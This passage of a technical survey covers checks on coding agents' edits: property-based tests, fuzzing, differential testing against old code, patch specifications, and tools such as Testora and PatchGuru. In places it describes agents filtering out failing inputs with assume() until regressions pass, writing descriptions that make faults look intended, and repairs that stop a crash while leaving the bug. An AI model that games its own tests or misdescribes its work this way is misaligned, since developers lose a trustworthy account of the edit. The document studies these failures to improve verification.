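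    lowered = [n.lower() for n in dedupe(names)]
    assert len(lowered) == len(set(lowered))
```

The middle part is the generator, and the last part checks that no two names in the result differ only in case. By default, Hypothesis runs the test on 100 generated lists. A later section covers which properties are worth checking.

When a test fails, Hypothesis shrinks the failing input by looking for a smaller one that still fails. The old function might first fail on a list of a dozen jumbled names, which Hypothesis would reduce to something like `["A", "a"]`. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud. A function was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks, and the test generated dictionaries with up to 100 entries. The reported failing input had two entries and a chunk size of one, which made it easy to see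 that the function returned the first chunk twice.

Shrinking is especially useful when the intended behaviour is unclear, because a person may have to decide whether the output is wrong, and two names are easier to judge than twelve. However, the library checks only that the smaller input still fails, so that input may be less realistic than the original or may fail for a different reason.

The main effort in property-based testing is writing the generator, which covers only the cases its author had in mind. The generator above uses 26 letters, so it never tests ß. Adding ß to the alphabet would be enough to produce pairs such as "straße" and "STRASSE", since Python's `swapcase()` turns ß into SS. The assertion accepts either treatment of that pair, as it should until the intended behaviour is decided.

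### Mutating inputs that already exist

An existing test often contains structure that a random generator would produce only by chance. Suppose an old test of the names function reads its list from the text `Ann,Bo,Ann`. The stored codes for a capital letter and its lowercase form differ by one bit. The text has ten characters of eight bits each, and flipping the right bit in any of the six letters of the two Anns gives two spellings of the same name, such as `Ann` and `ann`. Flipping one bit at random therefore exercises the edit in 6 of 80 cases, or 7.5%, and requires no knowledge of the function's purpose.

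Coverage-guided fuzzing, as described in *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram and Padhye, 2026), searches for inputs that reach new code by mutating earlier inputs. The fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, changes some of its bytes and runs the program while recording which branches execute. If the new input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and later mutates it further. Otherwise it discards the input. The method needs very little setup and can run for days, but it works poorly when inputs have a strict format. For example, most random changes to a program's source code make a compiler reject it immediately, so a fuzzer testing the compiler rarely gets past the first checks.

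Coverage is also a poor guide to the names edit. The list `["Ann", "Bo"]` already executes every part of `{n.lower(): n for n in names}`. If a fuzzer guided by coverage later tries a list with "Ann" and "ann", it runs no new code, so it won't keep that list to build on. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a finding by Inozemtseva and Holmes that coverage does not correlate strongly with a test suite's ability to find faults once the number of tests is held constant. Low coverage is still useful to know about, because no test can find a fault in code it never runs.

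Tools such as Zest combine a generator with a fuzzer. The generator makes its random choices by reading from a string of bytes, and the fuzzer mutates those bytes, so each mutation turns one well-formed input into another. Vikram and Padhye asked whether a good enough generator would make the fuzzer's search unnecessary. They had a coding agent read the source code of seven Java libraries and write a generator for each. In some versions, the agent also received counts of how many inputs took each branch. For example, 822 saved inputs to a compiler for a small Python-like language reached a check on the `+` operator, but only 24 took the branch for adding lists of different types, which leads to much more code.

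The agents' generators covered more branches than human-written ones for six of the seven libraries, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Adding coverage guidance significantly improved all the human-written generators, but usually added less than 3% to the agents' coverage, which was not significant. The experiment measured coverage rather than faults found, so it supports only the modest conclusion that an agent reading the code can write the structure of valid inputs into a generator, leaving a fuzzer less to discover.

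### Recorded traffic and inputs from a language model

A team can also record the inputs that a live system receives and replay a sample of them. Real customer names, for example, include the capitals, stray spaces and accents that people type. The team doesn't have to guess which inputs are realistic, and any problems the recordings expose are likely to affect users. But the recordings may contain personal data, and replaying them safely requires a copy of the system that can't send emails or charge cards. Recordings made before the edit also won't include uses of any new option it adds.

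A language model can write inputs based on the meaning of the request, which none of the other methods do. Given the sentence about duplicates, it will probably propose `["Ann", "ann"]` immediately, and it may also try ß. However, each input takes far more compute to generate than a random one, so there will be fewer of them. A model is also likely to miss the same cases when it writes the inputs as when it wrote the code.

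Combining methods can offset the small number of inputs that an LLM writes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced an early example, EvalPlus, which mutated LLM-written inputs to get many more. Applying it to the exercises in HumanEval produced HumanEval+, which exposed a substantial amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. HumanEval supplies a reference solution for each exercise, so anyone adding inputs can compute the expected outputs. A developer with a one-line request can generate inputs just as easily but has no reference solution to check the results against.

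### What a clean run establishes

If a generator draws inputs independently and the code fails on a share $p$ of them, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ inputs all pass, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.3% for 1,000 inputs and 3% for Hypothesis's default of 100. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, all $n$ inputs would pass less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the edit has a 95% chance of being right.

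The bound holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. Suppose the agent returns the old function unchanged and a tool runs it on 1,000 lists of random eight-letter names. All of them pass, so the bound puts the failure rate on such lists below 0.3%. That is correct, since the actual rate is about 2 in 10 billion, but the function still fails on every list the user cares about.

Recorded traffic has the right distribution for estimating how often users will see a failure, but it may contain few inputs that exercise the edit. If one customer list in 200 contains two spellings of a name, a sample of 1,000 lists includes about five. If all five pass, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate for such lists. Lowering that bound to 0.3% takes 1,000 such lists without a failure. The copying generator can supply them, though they may not resemble users' lists.

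The formula doesn't apply to coverage-guided fuzzing, where each input depends on what earlier inputs did. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) reports a 12-hour run in which the fuzzer AFL++ tried 98.2 million inputs on an interpreter and found no crashes or hangs. The inputs were mutations of one another, not an independent sample from any distribution a user would recognise, so dividing 3 by 98.2 million to claim a failure rate below 1 in 30 million would be invalid. The run is good evidence that crashes are hard to find with AFL++, but it provides no evidence about wrong answers because the fuzzer checked only for crashes and hangs.

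### Inputs the code was never meant to handle

Naziri and colleagues write the claim behind a property-based test as

$$\forall x \in X:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

where $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $\mathrm{pre}$ the precondition, $f$ the program and $P$ the property. The test can refute this claim only with an input that meets the precondition. Programmers often leave preconditions unwritten, particularly for internal functions, because the code that calls the function already guarantees them. A generator that doesn't know about the guarantee will break it and report a failure that can't happen in use. If the names function only ever receives strings, a crash on the number 7 is a false alarm. Unrealistic inputs also caused false alarms in PatchGuru, a tool that compares code before and after an edit.

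One remedy is to filter the inputs. In Hypothesis, calling `assume()` with a condition discards every input that doesn't meet it. Filtering works well when most inputs pass, as when a test of division has to avoid zero, but it is impractical when valid inputs are very rare. A tester who kept the naive generator and filtered for lists with two spellings of a name would discard nearly 5 billion lists of ten names for each one kept. In such cases the generator has to construct valid inputs directly.

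A filter can also hide faults. The PostgreSQL test above discards every query that the server rejects, so it can't detect a server that rejects valid queries. An agent can create the same problem by inferring the precondition from its own edit. Suppose the edit calls `n.lower()`, which crashes on `None`, a value the old names function accepted. If the agent sees the crash, decides that only strings are valid and filters out `None`, the test passes despite the regression. The old code and its callers are better evidence of what the function has to accept.

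The other remedy is to send inputs through the program's public interface. Suppose the names function runs only when a user imports an address file, and the import code drops empty entries first. A test that generates address files will never pass `None` to the function, and a user could upload any file that causes a failure. The tester doesn't have to discover the precondition, because the import code enforces it. However, a library function that anyone may call is itself the public interface, so only its documentation can narrow the inputs.

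Testing through the interface is slower, and it can hide the behaviour in question. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. Its manual explains which lines of the schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but its output doesn't show how it read a given line. An agent got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. The test writes 1,000 settings and then adds the line being checked, so an error means cronie read that line as another setting. Few testers would think of this, and the test depends on a limit unrelated to the property being tested.

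### Agents that write the generators and the tests

Maaz and colleagues built an agent that does the whole job for Python code. It is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a module, a file or a function.
2. Read its code and documentation.
3. Propose properties that the code, its documentation or its callers support.
4. Write Hypothesis tests for them.
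5. Run the tests and examine each failure. If it looks like a false alarm, go back and change the test.
6. Report the remaining failures, each with a short script that reproduces it.

The prompt tells the agent to read the code that calls a function to find out what inputs the function expects, and to treat a failure as a false alarm if every caller would have screened out the input. When a generator can't cover exactly the valid inputs, the agent is told to choose one that misses some of them over one that produces invalid ones.

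Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. They had the model score the reports, then sampled 50 from the top 80% and reviewed them by hand. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Under a revised scoring scheme, 18 of the 21 reports with the highest score were valid. The agent cost $5.56 per report, from which they estimate $9.93 per valid bug. That estimate applies the 56% to all 984 reports, but the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth, so the real figure is probably higher.

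Two reviewers judged each report separately, and their agreement before discussion was weak (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Much of the difficulty was in knowing what the code was for. In one case, the agent tested whether the date library dateutil always puts Easter on a Sunday, and found years in which one of the library's methods did not. The input generator had worked correctly, but the agent's expectation was wrong. The maintainers replied that the method intentionally gives the date in the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that this was confusing.

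Naziri and colleagues later gave the same agent a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and tested it on ten programs that included databases and compilers. Longer runs of the finished tests produced 627 distinct failures, and 9 of a random sample of 30 (30%) were real faults. For a simpler tool that writes tests from documentation and never runs them, 4 of 30 were real faults. The samples are too small to establish a difference between the tools, and the 30% isn't comparable with the earlier 56%, which counts only failures that the agent had already judged to be bugs. A developer who uses such tests on an edit can expect many failures that are not faults in the edit.

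Further sorting removes most of the false alarms. In a separate search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues had another agent discard doubtful failures, then read the remaining candidates themselves and reported 180 to the maintainers. The maintainers have confirmed 109, of which 65 were new, and rejected three. Of the 180 reports, 156 concerned wrong results rather than crashes or hangs, so a generator paired only with a crash detector would have missed them. Specialised fuzzers covered more code than the agent's tests in the two compilers and PostgreSQL, but less in PyTorch, a deep learning library. On the compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common.

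Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries for *PBT-Bench*, because bug reports can't reveal what an agent missed. They chose faults that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. Agents were given the documentation and had to write property-based tests that exposed the faults. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4%, and the newer Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When the prompt asked only for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39.3%, mainly because it stopped after exposing one fault. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation closed nearly all of the gap.

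Jing and colleagues also sampled the cases in which property-based tests missed a fault. In 31% the agent had used `assume()` to discard the inputs that would have triggered the fault, and in another 31% the generator's range was too narrow to include them. Both are side effects of the usual remedies for false alarms. An agent that narrows its generator after every suspicious failure will end up with a test that reports no failures, so it should keep a record of what it excluded. In one of Naziri and colleagues' runs, the agent reported a genuine-looking failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the calls that caused it.

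### Whether naming a technique helps

Developers may hope to get good inputs by adding "use property-based testing" or "use fuzzing" to a prompt. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Dan Luu (2026) tested 26 such prompt conditions, including one with no testing instruction. In each condition, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a decoder in Rust for Zstd, a compressed data format. Luu ran every condition 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted how many decoders passed every hidden test.

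No condition did far better than the rest, and the one without extra instructions did well above average. At the higher effort level, fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better on average than formal methods (tools that prove properties of code or of a model of it). Results at the lower level were mixed. Agents asked to write tests before code did worse than average. The two conditions in which agents used proptest, a property-based testing library for Rust, were among the best, and Luu attributes some of the benefit to its shrinking. But the condition that named QuickCheck, a similar library, did poorly, and Luu warns against reading much into the exact order.

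The agents' work explains the small differences better than the scores do. When told to fuzz, agents mostly fed the decoder random bytes or randomly changed valid files, and the decoder rejected nearly all of them early on. In only 10 of 160 runs did they generate random inputs with the structure of real Zstd data, and half of those runs found real bugs. Some hand-picked inputs were too symmetrical to reveal bugs. A common fault was to process a stream of bits in the wrong order, and some agents missed it because their test data was the same forwards and backwards. Others tested a feature that handles four streams with four identical ones, which can't reveal that the code has swapped them. Similarly, the list `["Ann", "Ann"]` can't test the names edit, because the old function and both readings of the edit all give the same output for it.

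Luu also wrote a short set of instructions that told agents to think of likely mistakes and alternative interpretations, find inputs on which the results would differ, and avoid random inputs that all end in the same error. These instructions had the highest score of all, although agents ignored parts of them and Luu considers them a rough draft. Advising agents on which inputs to choose may help more than naming a technique, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one draft and one main task.

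Luu gave the agents Zstd's full written specification and its published corrections, so missing requirements can't explain the agents' poor inputs. An agent with a one-line request would have to choose inputs without a document that defines the valid ones. In other respects, an edit may be easier to test than a new decoder, because the change is small and the old code shows which inputs the program already accepts. Luu's scores also measure the quality of the finished decoders, so they don't measure how well the same techniques would catch faults in another agent's edit.

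## Comparing behaviour before and after the edit

Once a tool has inputs, it needs a way to judge the outputs, and for an edit it can often use the old version of the code as a reference. A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares their behaviour. It can check thousands of inputs without anyone working out the expected outputs, but it doesn't show whether a difference is a fault or the change the user wanted.

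### Running the two versions

A differential test of an edit has six steps:

1. Build the code from just before the edit and the code with the edit applied, each in its own environment.
2. Give both versions the same input and the same starting state, including files, database contents and any random seed.
3. Record what each version does: the value it returns, any exception (the error a Python function raises when it can't continue) and any side effects, such as changes to a file.
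4. Remove irrelevant differences, such as timestamps.
5. Compare the records and set aside any difference that is on a list of approved changes.
6. Run the remaining cases again to see whether the difference persists.

Without isolation, one version can interfere with the other. Suppose an agent's edit removes repeats, ignoring case, by deleting items from the list it receives. If a test passes the same list to the new function and then to the old one, the new function shortens `["Ann", "ann"]` to `["Ann"]` before the old function receives it. Both return `["Ann"]`, so the test reports no difference. If each function gets a fresh copy, their outputs differ. A test that also compares side effects will show that the new function changes its caller's list, which the old one never did.

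Removing differences that seem irrelevant is risky because someone may rely on the details removed. Memory addresses are usually safe to ignore, since they vary from run to run. But if the test sorted both lists of names before comparing them, it would pass an edit that put the names in alphabetical order. If it ignored case, it would pass an edit that changed "Bo" to "bo".

Some outputs vary even when the code stays the same, for instance because a program prints a set in no fixed order. In *PATCHBENCH*, a benchmark for agents that repair security faults, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one version of the code three times and discarded any output that varied. This catches most unstable outputs, but an output that appears in either of two orders with equal probability will be the same in all three runs a quarter of the time.

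Each entry on the list of approved changes should describe the new result as well as the inputs. If an entry only allowed the result to differ for lists with two spellings of a name, an edit that returned an empty list for every such input would pass the check.

### When nothing should change

A refactoring changes the structure of code without changing its behaviour, so the old version can serve as an oracle for the new one, except where the old version already had faults. *P3* (Sharma, Schemmel and Cadar, 2025) gives an example in C. A function checks whether a string contains a digit by setting the variable `found` to 1 when it reaches one. A developer shortens the code but uses the wrong operator, so each digit flips `found` between 0 and 1. The new function is right about "a7" but wrong about "a42", because the second digit flips `found` back to 0. A fuzzer can find such an input if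 given a one-line requirement that `found` has the same final value in both versions.

A similar mistake went into an official release of `ls`, the Unix command that lists files, before a user reported it. The developers had rewritten some code for handling file paths and described the change as a refactoring. Cadar, Schemmel and Sharma (2023), in *Patch Specifications via Product Programs*, later added an assertion that the old and new code produce the same path, and two testing tools found inputs that violated it. Cadar and colleagues then applied the developers' fix and ran the tools again. They still found an input for which the original code produced `/x//a` and the fixed code produced `/x/a`. Both paths lead to the same file, so the difference is probably harmless, though Cadar and colleagues recommend documenting it.

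Migrations to a new language, library or platform also use the old system as the reference for correct behaviour. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, calls the old system the oracle and recommends differential tests for large migrations. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of this team's code. Osmani advises testing with random inputs or a sample of production traffic, normalising details such as whitespace, and keeping a list of approved differences between the two systems. He treats any other difference as a bug or a breaking change to be fixed. This advice comes from the company that makes the agent, and Osmani does not measure how many faults the tests catch.

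Even for a refactoring, a clean comparison doesn't prove that the two versions are equivalent. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) points out that no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically on all valid inputs. It uses a weaker standard, equivalence modulo tests, under which two edits are equivalent if each test in the project's suite passes for both or fails for both. If no test contains two spellings of a name, Readings A and B are equivalent by this standard. A differential test can distinguish them because it compares whole outputs, but only if one of its inputs contains two spellings.

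### When some behaviour should change

When an edit fixes a bug or adds a feature, the old version is wrong on the inputs whose results the edit is meant to change. In the names example, the old and new functions must agree on every list in which no two names differ only in case, such as `["Ann", "Bo"]`. They must differ on `["Ann", "ann"]`. The table applies these two rules to five possible edits.

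| Edit | `["Ann", "Bo"]` (must agree) | `["Ann", "ann"]` (must differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Old function, unchanged | `["Ann", "Bo"]`, passes | `["Ann", "ann"]`, fails |
| Reading A | `["Ann", "Bo"]`, passes | `["Ann"]`, passes |
| Reading B | `["Ann", "Bo"]`, passes | `["ann"]`, passes |
| Converts every name to lower case | `["ann", "bo"]`, fails | `["ann"]`, passes |
| Returns an empty list if spellings clash | `["Ann", "Bo"]`, passes | `[]`, passes |

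Both readings pass, as they should. Unfortunately, so does the last edit, since an empty list certainly differs from the old result.

*Poracle* (Ismayilzada, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "preservation condition" for a description of the inputs on which both versions must agree. It classifies an edit as incorrect if a tool finds an input that satisfies the condition but makes the two versions give different outputs. A preservation condition covers the middle column of the table but not the right-hand one.

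To reject the empty list, a check needs a rule for how the new output relates to the old one. Cadar and colleagues propose that developers write such rules, called patch specifications, for individual edits. Their simplest example is a program for the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The sequence should begin 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, but the old code produces 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The developer's fix shifts the sequence by one place, so the specification is

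$$F_{\text{new}}(n) = F_{\text{old}}(n-1)$$

This doesn't define the Fibonacci numbers, but it lets the faulty old code supply the expected output for every $n$ except $n = 0$.

A patch specification for the names example can work in the same way:

```python
def check(names):
    old = old_dedupe(list(names))
    new = new_dedupe(list(names))
    assert set(new) <= set(old)
    assert [n.lower() for n in new] == list(dict.fromkeys(n.lower() for n in old))
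```

The first assertion requires every name in the new result to appear in the old one with the same spelling. The second ignores case and requires the new result to list the same names in the same order, with each name once. Together they accept both readings and reject the other three edits in the table. If a list has no case variants, the new result has to match the old one exactly, so the check needs no separate rule for unchanged behaviour. But it should skip lists such as `["straße", "STRASSE"]`, because `lower()` would treat the two as different names when the user hasn't said whether they are.

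Some patch specifications are harder to write. Developers changed `expr`, a Unix command that evaluates expressions, to report an error for integers that are too large or too small. Cadar and colleagues didn't specify when the error should occur, because that would have meant repeating the edit's logic. They required only that both versions produce the same integer whenever the new one reports no error. This exposed a fault with negative numbers, but it would also have accepted an edit that always reported an error. The edit to `seq`, which prints sequences of numbers, moved the separators, and the specification needed several assertions about the contents of the two output buffers.

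Cadar and colleagues merged each pair of versions by hand into a single "product program" so that existing tools could test both at once. P3 automates this for most C code. It interleaves the statements of the two versions, renames the variables and gives each version its own input and output streams, so that one version can't use up the other's input. A developer still has to write any specification that goes beyond "nothing should change".

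### Judging differences against a description

Developers who have hundreds of edits to check are unlikely to write a specification for each. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that uses the title and description of a pull request instead. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, submitted for others to review.

An LLM reads the change and writes up to 40 short tests that call the project's public functions. Testora runs each test on both versions, in separate containers (isolated environments with their own files and software), and compares whatever the tests print, including error messages. It discards a test if both versions fail, reruns the others to filter out unstable differences, and shortens each test by deleting lines from the end for as long as the difference remains. For each surviving difference, an LLM answers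 five questions:

- Is the difference noteworthy, or is it minor, such as a new wording for an error message?
- Is it likely to come from randomness?
- Does the test use only public functions?
- Are the inputs ones that the documentation allows?
- Does the new output match what the developer intended?

Testora warns only if the difference is noteworthy, repeatable and unintended, and the test uses public functions with permitted inputs. For example, a pull request to SciPy, a library for scientific computing, added support for more kinds of array. It also changed the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285 for the same data. Nothing in the description explained the new result, so Testora reported the difference, and the developers confirmed the fault and fixed it. Another SciPy change, described as improving precision, altered the last few digits of a result, so Testora classified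 the difference as intended.

Pradel tested the LLM's judgement on 164 differences that he had labelled by hand, 25 of them unintended. With GPT-4o-mini, Testora found 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of its warnings were correct. Replacing the five questions with a single one about intention raised the share found to 91% but lowered the share of correct warnings to 24%.

If an agent writes its own pull request description, it may describe what the code does rather than what the user asked for. A sentence such as "names are now in lower case" would make a fault look intended. It is safer to judge the edit against the user's original request.

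Testora also misses some failures because it examines only differences in behaviour. If an agent returns the names function unchanged, both versions give the same output in every test. The LLM then has no difference to judge, so Testora raises no warning even though the agent made none of the requested changes.

### Checking that the intended change happened

*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) addresses this blind spot by using an LLM to turn the text of a pull request into assertions about both versions. The assertions cover behaviour that the edit should preserve, behaviour that it should change and behaviour that is new. For the names request, one assertion might require both versions to return the same result for `["Ann", "Bo"]`, and another might require the old function to return two names for `["Ann", "ann"]` and the new one to return one. If the user had also asked for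 an option to sort the names, the LLM would write assertions about sorting as new behaviour.

PatchGuru collects the pull request's title, description and discussion, along with any bug reports it links to, and has the LLM discard irrelevant material. The LLM then writes the assertions, some test inputs and a comparison program, which contains the old and new versions as two separate functions. PatchGuru inserts the real code and runs the program in a container. Its next step depends on the result:

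- If the program has a coding error, or an assertion about the old version fails, the LLM repairs the program or the assertion. PatchGuru assumes that the old version is correct, so it treats a failed assertion about it as the LLM's mistake.
- If everything passes, the LLM refines the oracle by making the assertions more general and adding inputs, especially edge cases.
- If an assertion about the new version fails, the LLM reviews the failure against the text and the code. This self-review ends in either a bug report or a corrected assertion.

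The loop stops when PatchGuru reports a bug, completes its rounds of refinement or has called the LLM 20 times.

In one case, refinement found a fault that the first assertions had missed. A user of Marshmallow, a Python library that checks and converts data, had complained that its URL validator rejected local file addresses such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip` because they contain no host name. A developer submitted a pull request to allow them. PatchGuru's first assertions required the old and new versions to accept an ordinary valid URL and reject an invalid one, and only the new version to accept a local file address. These assertions all passed. During refinement, the LLM added the address `FILE:///etc/passwd`, with the first part in capitals, and the new version rejected it. Self-review classified this as a bug, and the developers have since confirmed and fixed it.

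The old version also rejected the address in capitals, so Testora had no difference between the two versions to judge. The complaint was about missing host names, not capital letters, and PatchGuru inferred the expected behaviour from the general convention that the first part of a URL can be in either case. The developers agreed in this case, but an LLM that fills gaps from convention will sometimes require behaviour that nobody wanted.

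PatchGuru has no category for unsettled behaviour. Given the names request, the LLM could easily write an assertion that `["Ann", "ann"]` becomes `["Ann"]`. PatchGuru would then report a bug in an edit that followed Reading B, unless self-review removed the assertion.

### How well PatchGuru works

Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru on 400 pull requests, 100 from each of four Python projects: Keras, Marshmallow, pandas and SciPy. It produced a working oracle for 336. About half of the other 64 failed because of program errors that the LLM couldn't repair, and the rest because of problems with the LLM calls, such as length limits. Le-Cong and colleagues also ran Testora on the same pull requests with the same model, GPT-5-mini, and tried PatchGuru without some of its parts. In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were true.

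| Tool | Warnings | True warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuru | 39 | 24 | 0.62 |
| Testora | 22 | 7 | 0.32 |
| PatchGuru without refinement | 18 | 12 | 0.67 |
| PatchGuru without self-review | 195 | about 25 | about 0.13 |

The precision figures are rough because there were so few warnings, with 95% intervals of about 46% to 75% for PatchGuru and 16% to 53% for Testora. Pradel co-authored the PatchGuru study and helped to run Testora, so poor configuration probably doesn't explain the gap. Together the tools found 29 bugs, but only two were found by both, and PatchGuru missed five that Testora found. PatchGuru took an average of 8.9 minutes and cost about $0.07 per pull request.

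This study counts a warning as true if the code and its description disagree, even if the code is right. The code was at fault in 17 of the 24 true warnings. Twelve of these bugs were still present in the latest versions of the projects, and the developers confirmed all twelve and have fixed eleven. In the other seven true warnings, the description was at fault. One pandas description, for example, announced a new way of selecting data but didn't say that it works only for data with integer labels. Of all 39 warnings, 17 (44%) pointed to faulty code, which is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to accept an edit.

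Some of the code bugs show why it helps to have assertions that compare two versions. A change to pandas should have added one character at each end of some text output. PatchGuru's assertion was that removing the first and last characters of the new output would give the old output, but this failed for one of two similar text types. In Keras, a deep learning library, a fix for one problem made a function silently accept data of the wrong size. PatchGuru's assertion required both versions to raise an error for such data.

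Refinement doubled the number of bugs found, and self-review removed about 156 of 195 warnings. Le-Cong and colleagues checked 20 of the discarded warnings by hand and found one real bug. They estimate that self-review discarded only one real bug in total, but the true number could be several times higher because they left most of the discarded warnings unchecked.

They also planted small faults in the edited functions and counted how many each set of checks detected. The share detected, called the mutation score, was 0.70 for PatchGuru's oracles, 0.58 for the developers' own tests and 0.81 for both together, so each set caught faults that the other missed. For SciPy, they could run the developers' tests on only 29 pull requests. But mutation testing treats the edited code as correct and measures whether the checks detect further changes, so an oracle based on a wrong reading of the request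 could score just as well.

An LLM can also review an edit without running it. On the 24 pull requests where PatchGuru had found a bug, the review feature of OpenAI's Codex found 12 of the bugs. This comparison favours PatchGuru, because Le-Cong and colleagues chose pull requests where it had succeeded. On 40 of the 376 pull requests where PatchGuru had found nothing, Codex gave 23 warnings. Only two were correct, a precision of 0.09, but both identified bugs that PatchGuru had missed. At that rate, Codex would find about 19 bugs in all 376, although two bugs are too few for a reliable estimate.

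### Where the false alarms came from

Eight of PatchGuru's 15 false alarms came from unrealistic inputs. To run a function on its own, PatchGuru sometimes creates stand-ins for the objects the function normally receives, or passes values the function's callers would never send. Without these eight false alarms, its precision would have been 24 out of 31, or 77%. Testing through the public interface would avoid many of these false alarms.

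Three false alarms came from wrong assertions. In one, the LLM correctly identified that a pandas change should display an empty frozenset (a set that can't change) with curly braces, but it asserted that the output should be `frozenset()`, the usual Python form, instead of `frozenset({})`. A clearer request wouldn't have helped, because the developers had already stated the intended behaviour and the model followed the convention anyway.

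Two more false alarms came from details of the environment that PatchGuru hadn't reproduced. In the last two cases, Le-Cong and colleagues couldn't establish whether the warning was right, so they counted it as false. Most of the false alarms therefore had little to do with misreading the developers' intentions. Models may still misread intentions more often than these false alarms suggest, because self-review had already removed most of the bad assertions, and a wrong assertion raises no alarm if the edit happens to satisfy it.

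PatchGuru handles only pull requests that change a single function, because with several changed functions the comparison program would have to model how they interact. An agent often edits several functions, even for a simple request. PatchGuru also assumes that the old version is correct, so it can preserve old faults. For example, if the old names function wrongly dropped names containing a hyphen, PatchGuru would treat an assertion that those names should be kept as its own error.

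Le-Cong and colleagues didn't specifically choose pull requests written by agents, and the projects had already merged all of them, so reviewers and test suites had removed the more obvious faults. An agent's unreviewed edit is more likely to contain a fault, which would tend to raise the share of warnings that are true. But a pull request comes with a description, a discussion and often a linked bug report, whereas an agent's user may have typed one sentence. With less text to work from, the LLM would have to guess more of its assertions.

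### Choosing what to compare with

Comparing an edit with the old version works best when the request makes clear which inputs should change behaviour. Repairs to security faults nearly meet this condition, since the program should stop crashing on certain inputs and otherwise behave as before. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) tests such repairs by comparing the old and repaired programs on inputs that don't crash the old one. In one example, a wrong repair prevents a crash by rejecting every valid name. The repair passes the project's tests, but a single valid name exposes the fault because the old program accepts it and the repaired one doesn't.

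The evaluation used 134 correct repairs and 251 wrong ones made by altering developers' repairs. Running the repaired programs and watching for crashes caught 6% of the wrong repairs. Comparing the repaired programs' behaviour with the old program's on the same inputs caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct repairs. The 64% came from inputs that an LLM wrote to demonstrate a specific difference it had predicted. When a tool instead made the inputs by mutating the crashing input, without an LLM, the comparison caught only 10% of the wrong repairs.

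Whether an 18% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how many repairs are wrong. About two thirds were wrong in this dataset, so most warnings were true. If only 10 in 100 repairs were wrong, the method would flag about 6 of them and about 16 of the 90 correct repairs, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be true.

Many of the false alarms involved deliberate changes. In one program, the old code ignored an error and kept running, while the developers' repair stops and reports it. The comparison flags this repair because the old program is its only standard. Other false alarms arose because DeepDiff compares the values that the two programs write to variables as they run, so renaming a variable can look like a change in behaviour. Cadar and colleagues say that comparing intermediate values allows more precise assertions than checking the final output. Shen and colleagues compare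 only the final state, since two correct programs may reach the same result in different ways.

PatchBench judges repairs against a corrected version of the program instead of the old version. Shen and colleagues explain why with a bug in mruby, a version of the Ruby language. The old compiler passed some function arguments in the wrong form, which crashed certain programs and silently gave others the wrong arguments. An agent stopped the reported crash by adding a check where it occurred, but did not change the compiler. The programs that silently received wrong arguments would therefore behave as they did before the agent's repair, whereas the developers' repair would change their behaviour. A comparison with the old version would then favour the agent's repair, even though it left the bug in place.

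For each of 213 repair tasks, Shen and colleagues examined the developers' fix by hand, removed unrelated changes and discarded tasks where the fix didn't address the cause. They compared the agents' repairs with these reference fixes on ordinary inputs, and ran the project's tests and other inputs that crashed the old program. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks, but only 57% to 59% of their repairs passed every check.

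Reference fixes are useful for measuring agents, and PatchDiff, covered in a later section, also compares agents' edits with them. But a developer who already had a correct fix wouldn't need the agent's. A reference fix also reflects only one reading of the task. If the reference for the names request kept the first spelling, every edit that kept the last would fail the comparison, even though the request allows both.

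A developer who has no reference fix can write, or have an agent write, a separate implementation that is simple and slow. Osmani recommends this for optimised code, which should give the same results as a naive version known to be correct. For the names function, the simple version could compare each name with every name kept so far. It would be easy to inspect and would catch mistakes in a faster version on any list. But its author has to decide which spelling to keep and how to treat ß, so an edit that made the other choice would fail the comparison. Unless the user has settled those points, a check should use the simple version only on inputs where they don't arise, or compare only the parts of the output that are the same under every reasonable reading of the request.

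## Writing postconditions and invariants, and proving them

A postcondition can check the new behaviour directly, without comparing it with the old, and it doesn't have to state the exact output. For the names function, three conditions cover most of what the request makes clear:

- **P1:** no two names in the output match, ignoring case.
- **P2:** every name in the input matches some name in the output, ignoring case.
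- **P3:** every name in the output occurs in the input with exactly that spelling.

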